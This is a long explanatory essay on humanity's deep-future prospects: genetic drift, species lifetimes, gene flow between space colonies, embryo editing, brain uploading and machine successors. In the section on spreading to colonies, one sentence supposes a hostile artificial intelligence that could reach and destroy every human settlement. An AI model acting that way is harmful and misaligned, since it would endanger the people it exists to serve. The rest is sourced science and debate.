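Even if the human line beats these odds, its DNA would still change. Each generation adds about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ single-letter mutations per site, or around 70 in every child. Most are neutral, meaning they don't affect survival or breeding. If the mutation rate is μ, a population of N people produces 2Nμ new neutral mutations at each site per generation, since everyone has two copies of the genome. Each has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Multiplying these two numbers cancels N, so neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever the population size.

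With 25 years to a generation, 250 million years is 10 million generations, which at this mutation rate gives 0.12 neutral changes per site. Some sites would change more than once, so about 11% of neutral letters would differ from ours. After a billion years, about a third would differ. Humans and chimpanzees differ at roughly 1%, and that gap has built up along both lines of descent. The fossils that d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues discuss date the split between the two lines to at least 4.4, 6.2 or 7.2 million years ago, depending on which of the oldest specimens belong to either line.

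These figures make it very unlikely that an unmanaged human line would stay genetically the same. They do not show that people would look or think differently, because selection does not act on neutral mutations. A body can stay much the same for a very long time while its neutral DNA changes.

Horseshoe crabs are the usual example of a long-lived species. Animals recognisable as horseshoe crabs lived more than 440 million years ago, longer than the shortest estimate of the mammal window. But the ancient ones belong to other species and genera, as do the ancient relatives of the living coelacanths, fish that biologists knew only from fossils until 1938. Palaeontologists once assigned tadpole shrimps some 200 million years old to a living species, *Triops cancriformis*, but DNA comparisons suggest that the living species of *Triops* separated far more recently. Cycads look much as they did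 in the age of the dinosaurs, but the average cycad species lasts 15 million years. Silvestro and colleagues also allow for "cryptic" speciation, in which a lineage branches without any change visible in fossils, so fossils that look the same may come from a long series of species.

Selection can therefore keep a body plan stable for as long as the window lasts, but there is no good case of a single animal species lasting that long. The best examples of stable body plans come from ponds and shallow seas. If *Homo sapiens* followed their pattern, the survivors might look like us but be the hundredth species in the lineage.

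### What might make humans an exception

Some human traits are associated with long survival. Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018), in *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, studied 40 million years of North American fossil dogs and found that species at either extreme of meat-eating tended to die out sooner than those with mixed diets. People eat almost anything, live almost everywhere and number more than eight billion, all of which should lower their extinction risk, though large bodies and long generations sometimes raise it. Ordinary advantages like these might make a species last several times longer, but an even chance of surviving 250 million years would require an expected lifetime about 150 times the North American average.

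A large, well-mixed population also changes slowly. A mutation that raises the number of surviving children by 1% would take about 4,700 generations, or nearly 120,000 years, to spread through eight billion people who mated at random. It might take longer in real populations, which mix less well. Even so, two thousand such spreads could follow one another within the window for mammals. Mutations also pile up along each family line whatever the population's size, so the members of a huge population would move as far from us genetically as those of a small one, though they would vary more among themselves. Size and travel do prevent splitting, because a new branch usually needs a long period without interbreeding and few groups on Earth are still isolated.

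In BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Humans will evolve differently on Mars*, the biologist Scott Solomon says that humans are still evolving. Even if modern medicine weakens selection by helping people survive with harmful genes, evolution would continue. Each child has about 70 new mutations, of which a few are probably slightly harmful, and selection removes these over time. If medicine made them harmless, they would accumulate, much as cave fish lost their eyes once sight was no use to them. A lineage under no selection would therefore change its form more than horseshoe crabs have.

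The only strong reason to expect an exception is that people could use genetic engineering to stay as they are, correcting each generation against stored reference genomes. Gradual change would then no longer be the default, as long as the stored copies stayed accurate and people still wanted to use them. But the species could still die out. If it did so at the rate in Silvestro's simulation, about once every six million years, its chance of lasting 250 million years would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

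### What settling space would do

Spreading to other worlds would protect people against some of those dangers but make it harder to remain one species. In *Becoming Martian* (2026), Solomon, of Rice University, compares planets to islands, where isolated plants and animals often evolve into new species. He writes in *Space Babies and Martian Bones* that a settlement would have all the conditions for rapid change, because radiation would cause more mutations, the environment would be unfamiliar, and travel home would be rare.

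The size of the founding group matters because small populations lose genetic variety by chance faster than large ones. A population of N people loses about 1/(2N) of its variety each generation, so 100 settlers would lose about 0.5% and 10,000 would lose about 0.005%. *Mission to Mars* (2026), a book review in Physics World, reports that the first colonies would need 10,000 to 11,000 people.

Some of the changes people expect in humans on Mars would come from growing up there, not from evolution. Gravity on Mars is about a third of Earth's, and children might grow up with weak bones and muscles, or with immune systems that have never been exposed to most of Earth's microbes. They might never be able to visit Earth safely. But if a couple from Mars could raise a child on Earth, the child would probably have normal bones, because the parents' genes would not have changed. No one has lived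 in Martian gravity, and no one knows whether pregnancy is safe there.

The evolutionary changes would take many generations. Solomon told Pérez, in *Biologist Scott Solomon on "Becoming Martian"*, that Martians might become shorter, as island animals commonly do. If brittle bones made natural birth too dangerous and all babies were born by Caesarean section, heads might grow larger because they would no longer have to fit through the birth canal. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Humans may become Martians* adds new skin pigments against radiation and lower foot arches to his list. These are reasonable guesses from known mechanisms, but there is no evidence from even one generation born in space.

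How far the two populations diverged would depend mainly on contact. Geneticists measure the difference between populations with Fst, the share of all genetic variation that lies between them. It is 0 when two populations have the same mix of gene variants, and about 0.1 for people from different continents today. Chance pushes Fst up by about 1/(2N) per generation. Migrants push it down. If a fraction m of each generation comes from elsewhere, the probability that two gene copies in the same population both come from local parents is (1 − m)², or roughly 1 − 2m. The two effects balance when:

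Fst = 1/(4Nm + 1)

Fst depends only on Nm, the number of migrants per generation who go on to have children. One migrant per generation gives an Fst of 0.2, and ten give 0.02. One every ten generations gives 0.7, which means the populations share little variation. With no migrants, two colonies of 10,000 would take about 50,000 years to become as different as people from different continents are now.

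Efficient journeys between Earth and Mars are possible every 26 months, or eleven or twelve times in a generation. One settler at each opportunity would be enough to keep Fst near 0.02. But the rule applies to neutral variation, and selection can outweigh migration locally. A gene variant persists on Mars if its advantage there is larger than m. With ten migrants per generation into a colony of 10,000, m is 0.001, so a variant with a 1% advantage would easily persist. Martians could become well suited to Mars while sharing most of their genome with people on Earth.

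The migrants also have to survive and have children. Solomon thinks that disease, more than anything else, may be "the wedge that drives the separation between people on the two planets". If every traveller from Earth had to live in isolation, m would be zero however many came. Frozen sperm and eggs would avoid much of the problem, since they are easier to screen for disease.

Gene flow between neighbouring stars could continue even if each journey took centuries. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, a journey of 420 years at 1% of the speed of light. The formula depends on how many migrants arrive, not on how long they travel. A ship carrying forty settlers every thousand years amounts to one migrant per generation, which would hold Fst at about 0.2. Several generations could live aboard during the journey, as Bernal imagined, though Solomon thinks they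 would probably need artificial gravity. Hibernation is the alternative, but it is far beyond present technology. Gene flow across the Galaxy would be harder to maintain, because a ship at the same speed would take ten million years to cross it, several times the average lifetime of a mammal species.

Even without contact, populations take a long time to become separate species. *Hominin interbreeding and the evolution of human variation* dates the separate development of Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group, to about 300,000 years ago onwards, and some estimates of the Neanderthal split are nearly twice as old. Yet *Homo sapiens* interbred considerably with such groups when they met again. People in an isolated Mars colony would probably take several hundred thousand years, and perhaps more than a million, to become unable to have children with people on Earth. That could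 happen more than a hundred times in 250 million years.

Engineering could be much faster. Rees expects settlers to use it more than anyone else, and in *Curtains For Us All?* he says that pioneers on Mars would be beyond the reach of any rules Earth made about it.

### Whether branching is a danger

Some writers think this divergence is a reason to stay at home. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would increase the risk of catastrophe in six ways, which Gottlieb (2023) lists in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* Colonies would bring new kinds of war, and a civilisation that could deflect asteroids could also aim them. Restraints on dangerous technology would weaken, totalitarian rule would become easier, and people would invent hazards no one has yet thought of. The remaining risk is "alien generation", in which settlers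 diverge in body, culture and belief until they are aliens to one another.

The philosopher Phil Torres made a similar case in the journal *Futures* in 2018, arguing that colonists would evolve into many posthuman species with different emotions, ideas and political traditions, and would find it hard to understand or trust each other. They would be too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without such a government live in constant fear of attack, and Torres expects the same of civilisations with powerful weapons. The article concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable, as quoted on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) adds that settling the universe could make the annihilation of the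 human race more likely.

The point about government has some historical support. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government fails when messages take more than about three months to arrive or armies more than about six. Gottlieb infers that no government could extend much beyond six light-months, a limit that easily includes Mars but falls far short of Proxima Centauri. Occasional migration could therefore keep two star systems within one species even if they were too far apart to share a government. Colonies could lose a common government long before they stopped being able to interbreed, so the danger Torres describes could arise before speciation.

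In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2019), a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that aggression and territorial instincts come from natural selection, and that beings who design themselves would leave them behind. This is the weakest part of his reply, because it would not cover colonists who kept evolving in the ordinary way. He also argues that beings intent on building spaceships would crowd out beings intent on making paperclips, which is selection of the kind he says would be over.

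His military argument is better. Wars of plunder would be pointless, because an attacker would have to cross light years with whatever it could carry and face defenders with the resources of a whole planetary system, while billions of undefended stars had the same materials. The argument is weaker against wars of fear, where the aim is to destroy a neighbour before it becomes dangerous. Ćirković thinks the weapons used in such wars would be less formidable than Torres supposes, and calculates that a device able to scatter the stars of our galaxy would have to release energy equivalent to the mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

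Ćirković and Gottlieb object that much of this divergence would happen without space travel. Genetic and cybernetic modification could produce very different kinds of people on Earth, living within easy reach of one another. Ćirković adds that anyone who wanted to prevent war by preventing diversity would need to control how people change everywhere, which he regards as an argument for repression. This is a fair reply to the claim that settling space is uniquely dangerous, but Torres can still say that distance makes disputes harder to settle, whatever their cause.

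The argument for spreading out is that a single disaster is unlikely to destroy every colony. Gottlieb accepts this for many risks, but not for a hostile artificial intelligence, which could probably reach them all. Separation alone, however, adds little time. If a million isolated colonies each lasted a million years on average, the last would be gone after about 14 million years. The species could last far longer only if living colonies resettled dead ones faster than colonies died. The ships carrying the migrants who hold the species together could also carry a disease or weapon that could destroy it.

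Several human species lived at the same time in prehistory, but that precedent is ambiguous. Van Holstein and Foley found that species of *Homo* died out less often when more of those species were alive, the reverse of what biologists usually expect when similar species compete. Part of that pattern may come from the final period, when human species disappeared one after another until only ours remained. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of the others to extinction.

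## Engineered descendants and uploaded minds

Natural selection would take nearly 120,000 years to spread one mildly useful mutation through eight billion people. Parents who could safely edit their embryos could give it to all their children in one generation. If many parents did so, people could have descendants very unlike themselves within centuries, long before the Sun or the continents forced anyone to change. Rees expects settlers on Mars to begin this change and thinks they might also download themselves into machines.

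### How embryo editing works

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of a fertilised egg, or of the egg or sperm before fertilisation, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short strand of RNA to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut both strands there. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few letters of DNA, which can disable a gene. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9 to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that a third edited baby had been born, and He Jiankui spent three years in prison.

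Cutting both strands can also rearrange or destroy whole chromosomes (Slaughter, 2026, *Article Watch, August 2026*). A newer method, base editing, cuts only one strand and swaps a single letter. In 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used it on one-cell human embryos not intended for pregnancy, editing a gene that regulates cholesterol and two that make the fetal form of haemoglobin. The embryos showed no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. But they survived only when the team delivered the editor as a protein, and stopped developing when it was delivered as RNA. Most were also mosaics, meaning their cells did not all carry the same changes. Egli's group thinks that editing five to twelve hours after fertilisation would prevent mosaicism, and says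 that clinical use would be premature.

A team at the University of Cambridge used base editing to disable a gene called NANOG, and found that human embryos need it to form the cells that become the body. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (2026) also reports that the edited embryos still had another early tissue, which doesn't develop properly in mouse embryos without the gene. Animal tests are therefore an imperfect guide to what an edit will do in people. For now, researchers can change one or two DNA letters in a few well-studied genes, but with errors that no doctor would accept in a pregnancy.

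### Traits with thousands of causes

Most of the traits that would make descendants look or think differently depend on many genes. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, give height as an example. A typical variant changes height by about a millimetre or less, and geneticists have linked about 12,000 places in the genome to it. In most cases they don't know which DNA letter is responsible, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together.

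Parents can already choose among embryos without editing them. Companies add up the risk variants in each embryo that a couple produces by in vitro fertilisation, and doctors transfer one with a good score, a practice that *PEStimate* (2026) describes. The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos is:

G = E(n) × √(R / 2)

G is the gain in standard deviations of the trait, and R is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. R is divided by two because about half of that variation occurs among siblings. E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and it grows slowly, from 1.5 for ten embryos to 3.9 for ten thousand. If the score explains an eighth of the variation, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 0.4 standard deviations, and gaining a full standard deviation would take roughly 20,000. Visscher and colleagues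 likewise cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands.

Editing could do far more, because it can add protective variants that neither parent has. In a model by Visscher and colleagues, editing ten variants cuts the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and editing five lowers LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. These figures assume that geneticists have identified the right variants. If they were wrong about the two most important variants for coronary artery disease, the predicted risk reduction would fall from 32-fold to less than tenfold. Many variants also affect several traits, so a change that prevents one disease may promote another. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection usually removes them. An embryo edited for an extreme trait might not survive.

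Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants at once could become technically possible in about thirty years. Even if it took ten times as long, that would be only three centuries.

### How many generations to a new species

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) places the boundary between humans and posthumans at the point where couples from the two groups can no longer have viable children. How soon a population would reach that point depends mostly on whether anyone intends it to.

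Choosing among embryos would not by itself create a barrier to interbreeding, however long people did it, because it only picks from variants that already exist in people who can have children with one another. A population that only selected its embryos would separate from present humans at about the natural pace, taking 300,000 to a million years, or 12,000 to 40,000 generations of 25 years.

Editing would speed this up. Each child has about 70 new mutations across two copies of the genome, or about 35 per copy, so two isolated populations diverge by about 70 letters a generation. If one population also edited 200 new letters each generation, the gap would grow by 270, nearly four times as fast, and would reach the same size in 3,000 to 10,000 generations. This assumes that an edit is as likely as a random mutation to make two populations incompatible. Edits hit working genes more often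 than mutations do, so the true number of generations could be lower. But many edits would copy variants that some people already carry, which would make it higher. Rueda also mentions borrowing genes for physical abilities from other animals, but the effect of that on fertility is unknown.

Engineers could create a reproductive barrier much faster. They could exchange pieces between two different chromosomes, in both copies of the genome, without damaging any gene. People with this exchange would be healthy and fertile with each other. A child of one of them and an unedited person would also be healthy, but about half of that child's eggs or sperm would lack some genes and carry too many copies of others. With ten such exchanges on different chromosomes, only about one egg or sperm in a thousand would be complete, and the child would be almost sterile.

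| Method | Main assumption | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection only | Isolation arises at the natural pace | 12,000 to 40,000 | 300,000 to 1 million |
| 200 new edits per generation | Edits cause incompatibility as often as mutations | 3,000 to 10,000 | 80,000 to 260,000 |
| Ten deliberate chromosome exchanges | One exchange every one or two generations | 10 to 20 | 250 to 500 |

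All three rows are based on the assumption that everyone in the group takes part and that members have children only with each other. The time in the last row could be even shorter. Geneticists have changed just a few genes in fruit flies to make strains that produce no living young with ordinary flies. No one has tried this in humans, and people able to build such a barrier could probably get round it in a fertility clinic, so the two groups would stay separate only if they wanted to. If parents edited for health or ability, their descendants would differ from us in many ways but still belong to our species for tens of thousands of years.

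### The law, the companies and a proposed ban

US regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, NPR (2025) reported when the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company that aimed to do so. For the past three decades, Congress has also barred federal money for most research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private and foreign money is still available and paid for Egli's experiment.

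Three start-ups were pursuing edited babies in 2025. Bootstrap Bio stopped work late that year, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). Tie then founded Origin Genomics. The same campaign group reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to get round the federal ban through state "Right to Try" laws. In *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Stein (2026) reported in September that Origin was testing its methods on cells. The third company, Preventive, has looked at working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, a reporter told KQED. One permissive country may be enough for such a company, so national bans are a weak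 barrier over centuries.

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty that would oblige countries to outlaw any pregnancy begun by cloning or with embryos, eggs or sperm deliberately altered in heritable ways. They argued that altering the species affects everyone, so only a body representing everyone could approve it. They also feared that a new species might regard ordinary humans as inferiors to enslave or kill, and that ordinary humans might attack first to prevent this. They therefore called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

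Nick Bostrom's 2005 reply, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, argues that a clean split into two species is unlikely. He expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who had none. Societies already contain people of very unequal abilities, and their laws stop the strong from enslaving the weak. Bostrom also argued that societies could give posthumans full moral status without taking it from anyone else, as many have done for people they once excluded.

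The estimates in the table support Bostrom's view of a continuum, at least where everyone lives within reach of everyone else. They also suggest that the treaty bans more than its purpose requires, since correcting one disease gene does not create a new species. A defender of the treaty could answer that a ban on all heritable changes is easier to enforce than a limit on their number. The species boundary does little to support either side's argument about violence, because people have enslaved and massacred members of their own species throughout history. Bostrom's confidence in law is least justified for colonies too far apart to share a government.

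### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Surgeons already replace hips, heart valves and the lenses of eyes, and nobody doubts that the patients are human. Proponents of gradual replacement would extend this to the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one version in *Mind Children* (1988). The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates its neurons. Electrodes let the patient switch between the tissue and the program. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. In other versions, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time, leaving an artificial brain inside the skull. Proponents like the procedure because there is no moment at which the old mind stops and a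 new one starts, though whether the same person survives is a philosophical question.

The engineering needed to replace a brain's neurons is a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes Neuralink's implant, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads and lets paralysed people move a cursor. The implant records from neurons but does not replace them, and in one patient some of the threads slipped out of place. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing them all within ten years would mean about 270 every second.

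It is also unknown how much of a neuron a replacement has to copy. Neurons respond to hormones and hundreds of slow-acting signalling molecules as well as to electrical pulses, and they grow and lose connections throughout life. A device could pass Moravec's test for an hour and still fail to learn anything over the following year. The test also relies on the patient's judgement, which the surgery could impair. Some stroke patients, for example, insist that a paralysed arm works perfectly well.

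### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Uploading a mind in one operation takes three steps. The first is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The second step is to write equations for how each neuron and each synapse (a connection between neurons) behaves. The third is to run this model on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body that provides sensory input and carries out movements.

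Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces what causes those outputs inside the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. Asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably generate a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

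The table shows how far the scanning has got. The fruit fly figures come from the companion site to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and the rest come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Best map that shows individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, with about 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
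| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain, with about 16,000 cells |

Even these maps are only partly corrected. Researchers had corrected only a small fraction of the neurons in the mouse map when they published it in 2025, and the first release of the human map included 104 corrected cells. Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times that mapping a whole mouse brain with current methods would take decades or centuries.

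Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need ten years to image a human brain. Before compression, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Most of the cost of mapping brains has come from correcting errors. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust put the imaging of a whole mouse brain at $200 to $300 million and the human proofreading at $7 to $21 billion. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. Better software has since cut the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre to roughly that of imaging it.

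The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm, finished in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the price kept halving every five or six years, as it has on average since 1986, it would reach one cent in about seventy years, and a whole human brain would cost about a billion dollars. This extrapolates from few data points, all from small animals, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. But the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is so long that an error of several centuries would hardly matter.

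Missing data is a more serious problem than cost. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the receptors, ion channels and signalling molecules that determine what a connection does. Researchers could make up for this by recording living neurons, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that doing so for a human brain will probably never be possible. Without such recordings, modellers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure, which they cannot yet do even for small animals. They also do not know which details an emulation needs. Different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so a model that matches a brain's activity may still be wrong.

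Computing power is closer to sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the connections from medical scans that could not distinguish single cells, so the model had as many neurons as a human brain but did not reproduce any person's memories.

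In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. The model covered more than 125,000 neurons, and the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Posts online called it a "fruit fly upload", but Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objects that the field has not agreed on what would count as success. The objection is fair, since modellers working from a map of a fly's wiring have to assume the strengths of its synapses. Nobody has shown that the model retained anything the original fly had learned, and an upload of a person would have to retain what that person had learned.

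### What each route passes on

Edited descendants, people with replaced brains and uploads would inherit very different things from us.

| Route | Genes | Brain structure | Memories | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descendants | Nearly all at first, fewer with each round of editing | Grows afresh in each child | None | Learned from parents and society |
| Gradual replacement | Lost with the last living cells | Preserved as far as the devices copy it | Preserved if the devices copy whatever stores them | Carried by the patient |
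| Upload | None, unless someone stores the sequence | Copied at the resolution of the scan | Copied if the scan captures whatever stores them | Carried by the upload |

Two hundred edits would change less than one letter in ten million of a genome, so the first edited children would be genetically closer to their parents than unrelated people are to each other. At two hundred edits per generation, their descendants could accumulate two million edits over ten thousand generations. Their culture could change much faster, since children raised differently can lose a language in a single generation.

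Uploads and people with replaced brains could keep the memories and character of a particular adult, which children do not inherit. But neither could have biological children unless they had stored eggs or sperm. Brain replacement would not be passed on, so each new generation would have to be born and then treated. Uploads could multiply by copying, if there were enough computers to run them, and the copies would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences. A billion uploads might therefore come from scans of a hundred people, and would directly inherit from everyone else alive at the time only what those hundred had learned from them.

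## Machine successors

Unlike uploads, machine successors would not start from anyone's brain. Many writers besides Rees expect them, rather than any living thing, to outlast a habitable Earth. Machines do not breathe or eat, they can stay switched off for years, and their software can travel as stored data.

Hans Moravec, who imagined the robot surgeon, argued early that space suits machines better than living things. Moravec (1994), *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, says the sunlit vacuum of space is "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics" as it is deadly to the chemistry of life. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material and energy to grow to almost any size. In the theory of history behind this argument, people inherit both genes and culture, and culture has so far needed living people to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves,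 Moravec argued, they can pass culture from one generation to the next without us. In *Mind Children*, our DNA finds itself "out of a job" (excerpted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*).

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, expected people to turn themselves into machines by replacing worn organs, then parts of the brain, and finally the whole brain. He therefore saw no sense in talking of "us" and "them", and adopted Moravec's name for intelligent machines, "mind-children". He also thought they could run a million times faster than a brain, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year. A journey of four centuries would then seem to last 400 million years, so a traveller of this kind would have to slow its clock or switch itself off.

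The historian of astronomy Steven Dick extended the idea to other civilisations. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, he proposes that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is artificial and a product of culture. His argument rests on what *The Postbiological Universe* calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the main force in cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, so a culture that can improve intelligence will do so. Any civilisation thousands or millions of years older than ours has had time to do this. The principle is a strong assumption, because human societies often put religion, equality or safety ahead of intelligence, and several countries forbid the embryo editing that might increase it. A culture could also build clever machines and keep them as tools. But Dick's conclusion could hold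 even if only a few groups followed the principle, since they could spread much further than the rest.

### Crossing to another star

At 1% of the speed of light, the journey to Proxima Centauri takes 420 years. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, would take about 75,000 years.

Machines' clearest advantage is their tolerance of radiation. An instrument inside the spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover to Mars measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day, a rate at which an astronaut would reach NASA's career limit in eleven months. Materials received about 0.18 grays a year, which adds up to about 75 grays over 420 years and 13,000 over 75,000 years. Ordinary chips start to fail somewhere between tens and hundreds of grays, while chips hardened for space can withstand between 1,000 and 10,000. Hardened electronics could therefore easily survive the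 420-year trip, even if the dose between the stars is several times higher, as it may well be without the Sun's magnetic field to deflect particles. On the 75,000-year trip at Voyager's speed, they would probably fail unless the ship carried thick shielding.

People could survive the trip too, but their shielding would be very heavy. Earth's atmosphere puts about ten tonnes of air above every square metre of ground. Giving one of Bernal's ten-mile globes the same protection would take some eight billion tonnes of material, and accelerating that mass to 1% of light speed would take about 60,000 years of the world's present energy consumption. A one-tonne probe would need the output of a large power station for seven weeks to reach the same speed, not counting losses or the energy needed to slow down at the destination. A smaller crewed ship would need less energy than the globe, but still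 more than the probe.

In *The Case for Technosignatures*, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) likewise think robots would be easier to send than crews, because nobody has to keep them alive on the way, but they warn that this advantage may be overstated. People might travel in suspended animation, or a ship could carry DNA sequences in computer memory and make living humans from them on arrival. Close encounters between drifting stars can also cut the cost of a launch to a tenth of the average. If DNA can cross space as data, humans as well as machines could travel as information, although machines would have to build the laboratory and bring up the first children.

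A machine mind could travel even faster by radio if a receiver and a computer were already at the destination. At the speed of light, the signal would take 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, but sending the whole file might take much longer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At Voyager 1's normal rate of 160 bits a second, sending that file would take about 1,600 years, longer than a ship would need to deliver it on a drive. Solving this would require building stronger transmitters.

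### Hardware wears out

Dormancy is of limited use because a machine still needs power to wake up and memory that lasts. Probes far from any star rely on the heat of decaying plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years, so less than 4% of it would remain after 420 years. Americium-241, with a half-life of 432 years, would still have half its power. Flash memory loses its data after about a decade without electricity, though patterns etched into quartz glass might last for billions of years.

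Voyager 1 is among the best evidence of how long complex electronics can work. It left Earth in 1977 and was still sending data more than 47 years later. Engineers have switched off most of its instruments to save power. When a memory chip failed in 2023, they found the fault from 24 billion kilometres away and moved the affected code to other parts of the memory. Without people to fix it, the fault would have ended the useful part of the mission.

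Suppose the parts of an interstellar ship last 50 years on average and fail at random. On a 420-year journey, each part would fail eight or nine times. A ship carrying twenty spares of each would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of running out of any given part, but with a thousand kinds of part, it would have roughly a 16% chance of running out of at least one. On a 75,000-year journey, each part would fail about 1,500 times, and nobody would pack that many spares. A slow ship would therefore need a workshop that could turn broken parts into new ones.

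The same goes for machines that stay in the solar system. In a billion years they would replace each part that lasts 50 years twenty million times. They would have to renew themselves continually, as a living population does, and copy their designs without letting errors build up.

### An uninhabitable Earth as a home for machines

Wright and colleagues are astronomers who study which signs of life to look for around other stars, and their answer depends on how long technology lasts. They argue that technology can outlive both its makers and their biosphere. Solar collectors covering part of an airless moon might stay detectable for hundreds of millions of years, and automation could keep some equipment running after its builders had gone. An Earth that could no longer support life could still host technology, "as Mars does".

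Seen through a telescope, a field of dead solar panels is as good a sign of a civilisation as a working one, but a machine successor has to keep working. The machines on Mars all came from Earth, and people there still plan what they do. Opportunity, one of the most durable, lasted more than fourteen years before a dust storm cut off its sunlight, and nobody was there to clean it.

Mars is also cold, whereas Earth will become hot. Many industrial chips are rated to 85 °C and military ones to 125 °C, so machines could keep working in most places even at the 75 °C average of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's hotter extreme. They might outlast animals by several hundred million years, or longer if oxygen runs out early. A runaway greenhouse would end this advantage by heating the ground to 1,100 °C, which is hot enough to melt aluminium. The longest-lived lander on Venus, at less than half that temperature,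 worked for just over two hours. Machines on the surface would have to leave Earth, shade it or move it, just as people would.

### What a self-copying factory needs

To solve the problem of wear, Minsky proposed a general-purpose assembler that places atoms one by one. If it took a week to copy itself, there would be a billion copies in less than a year, since thirty doublings are enough. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes unlimited raw material and energy, and nobody has built such an assembler.

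With more familiar engineering, a self-copying system would have to collect energy, mine and refine ore, make, assemble and test every part, and repair the machines that do all this. A NASA study in 1980 sketched a lunar factory that would begin as a 100-tonne seed and copy itself in about a year. Its engineers allowed that light, difficult parts such as microchips might keep coming from Earth. If the factory could make 96% of its own mass, each copy would need four tonnes of imports, a manageable shipment to the Moon. At another star there would be no supplier, so the same factory could not make a single complete copy.

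Chips are the hardest part. A machine that prints the most advanced ones weighs about 180 tonnes, more than the entire NASA seed, and contains over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Older designs need much simpler equipment, and Voyager's computers show that a machine can do a lot with 1970s electronics. An artificial mind on the scale of today's would need far more, so a thinking successor may need a much larger minimum factory than a simple probe. Wright and colleagues think self-replicating probes are "not far removed" from present human abilities. This is plausible for a system that makes its own frames and panels and gets its chips from home, but much less plausible for one that makes everything.

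### How far machines have come

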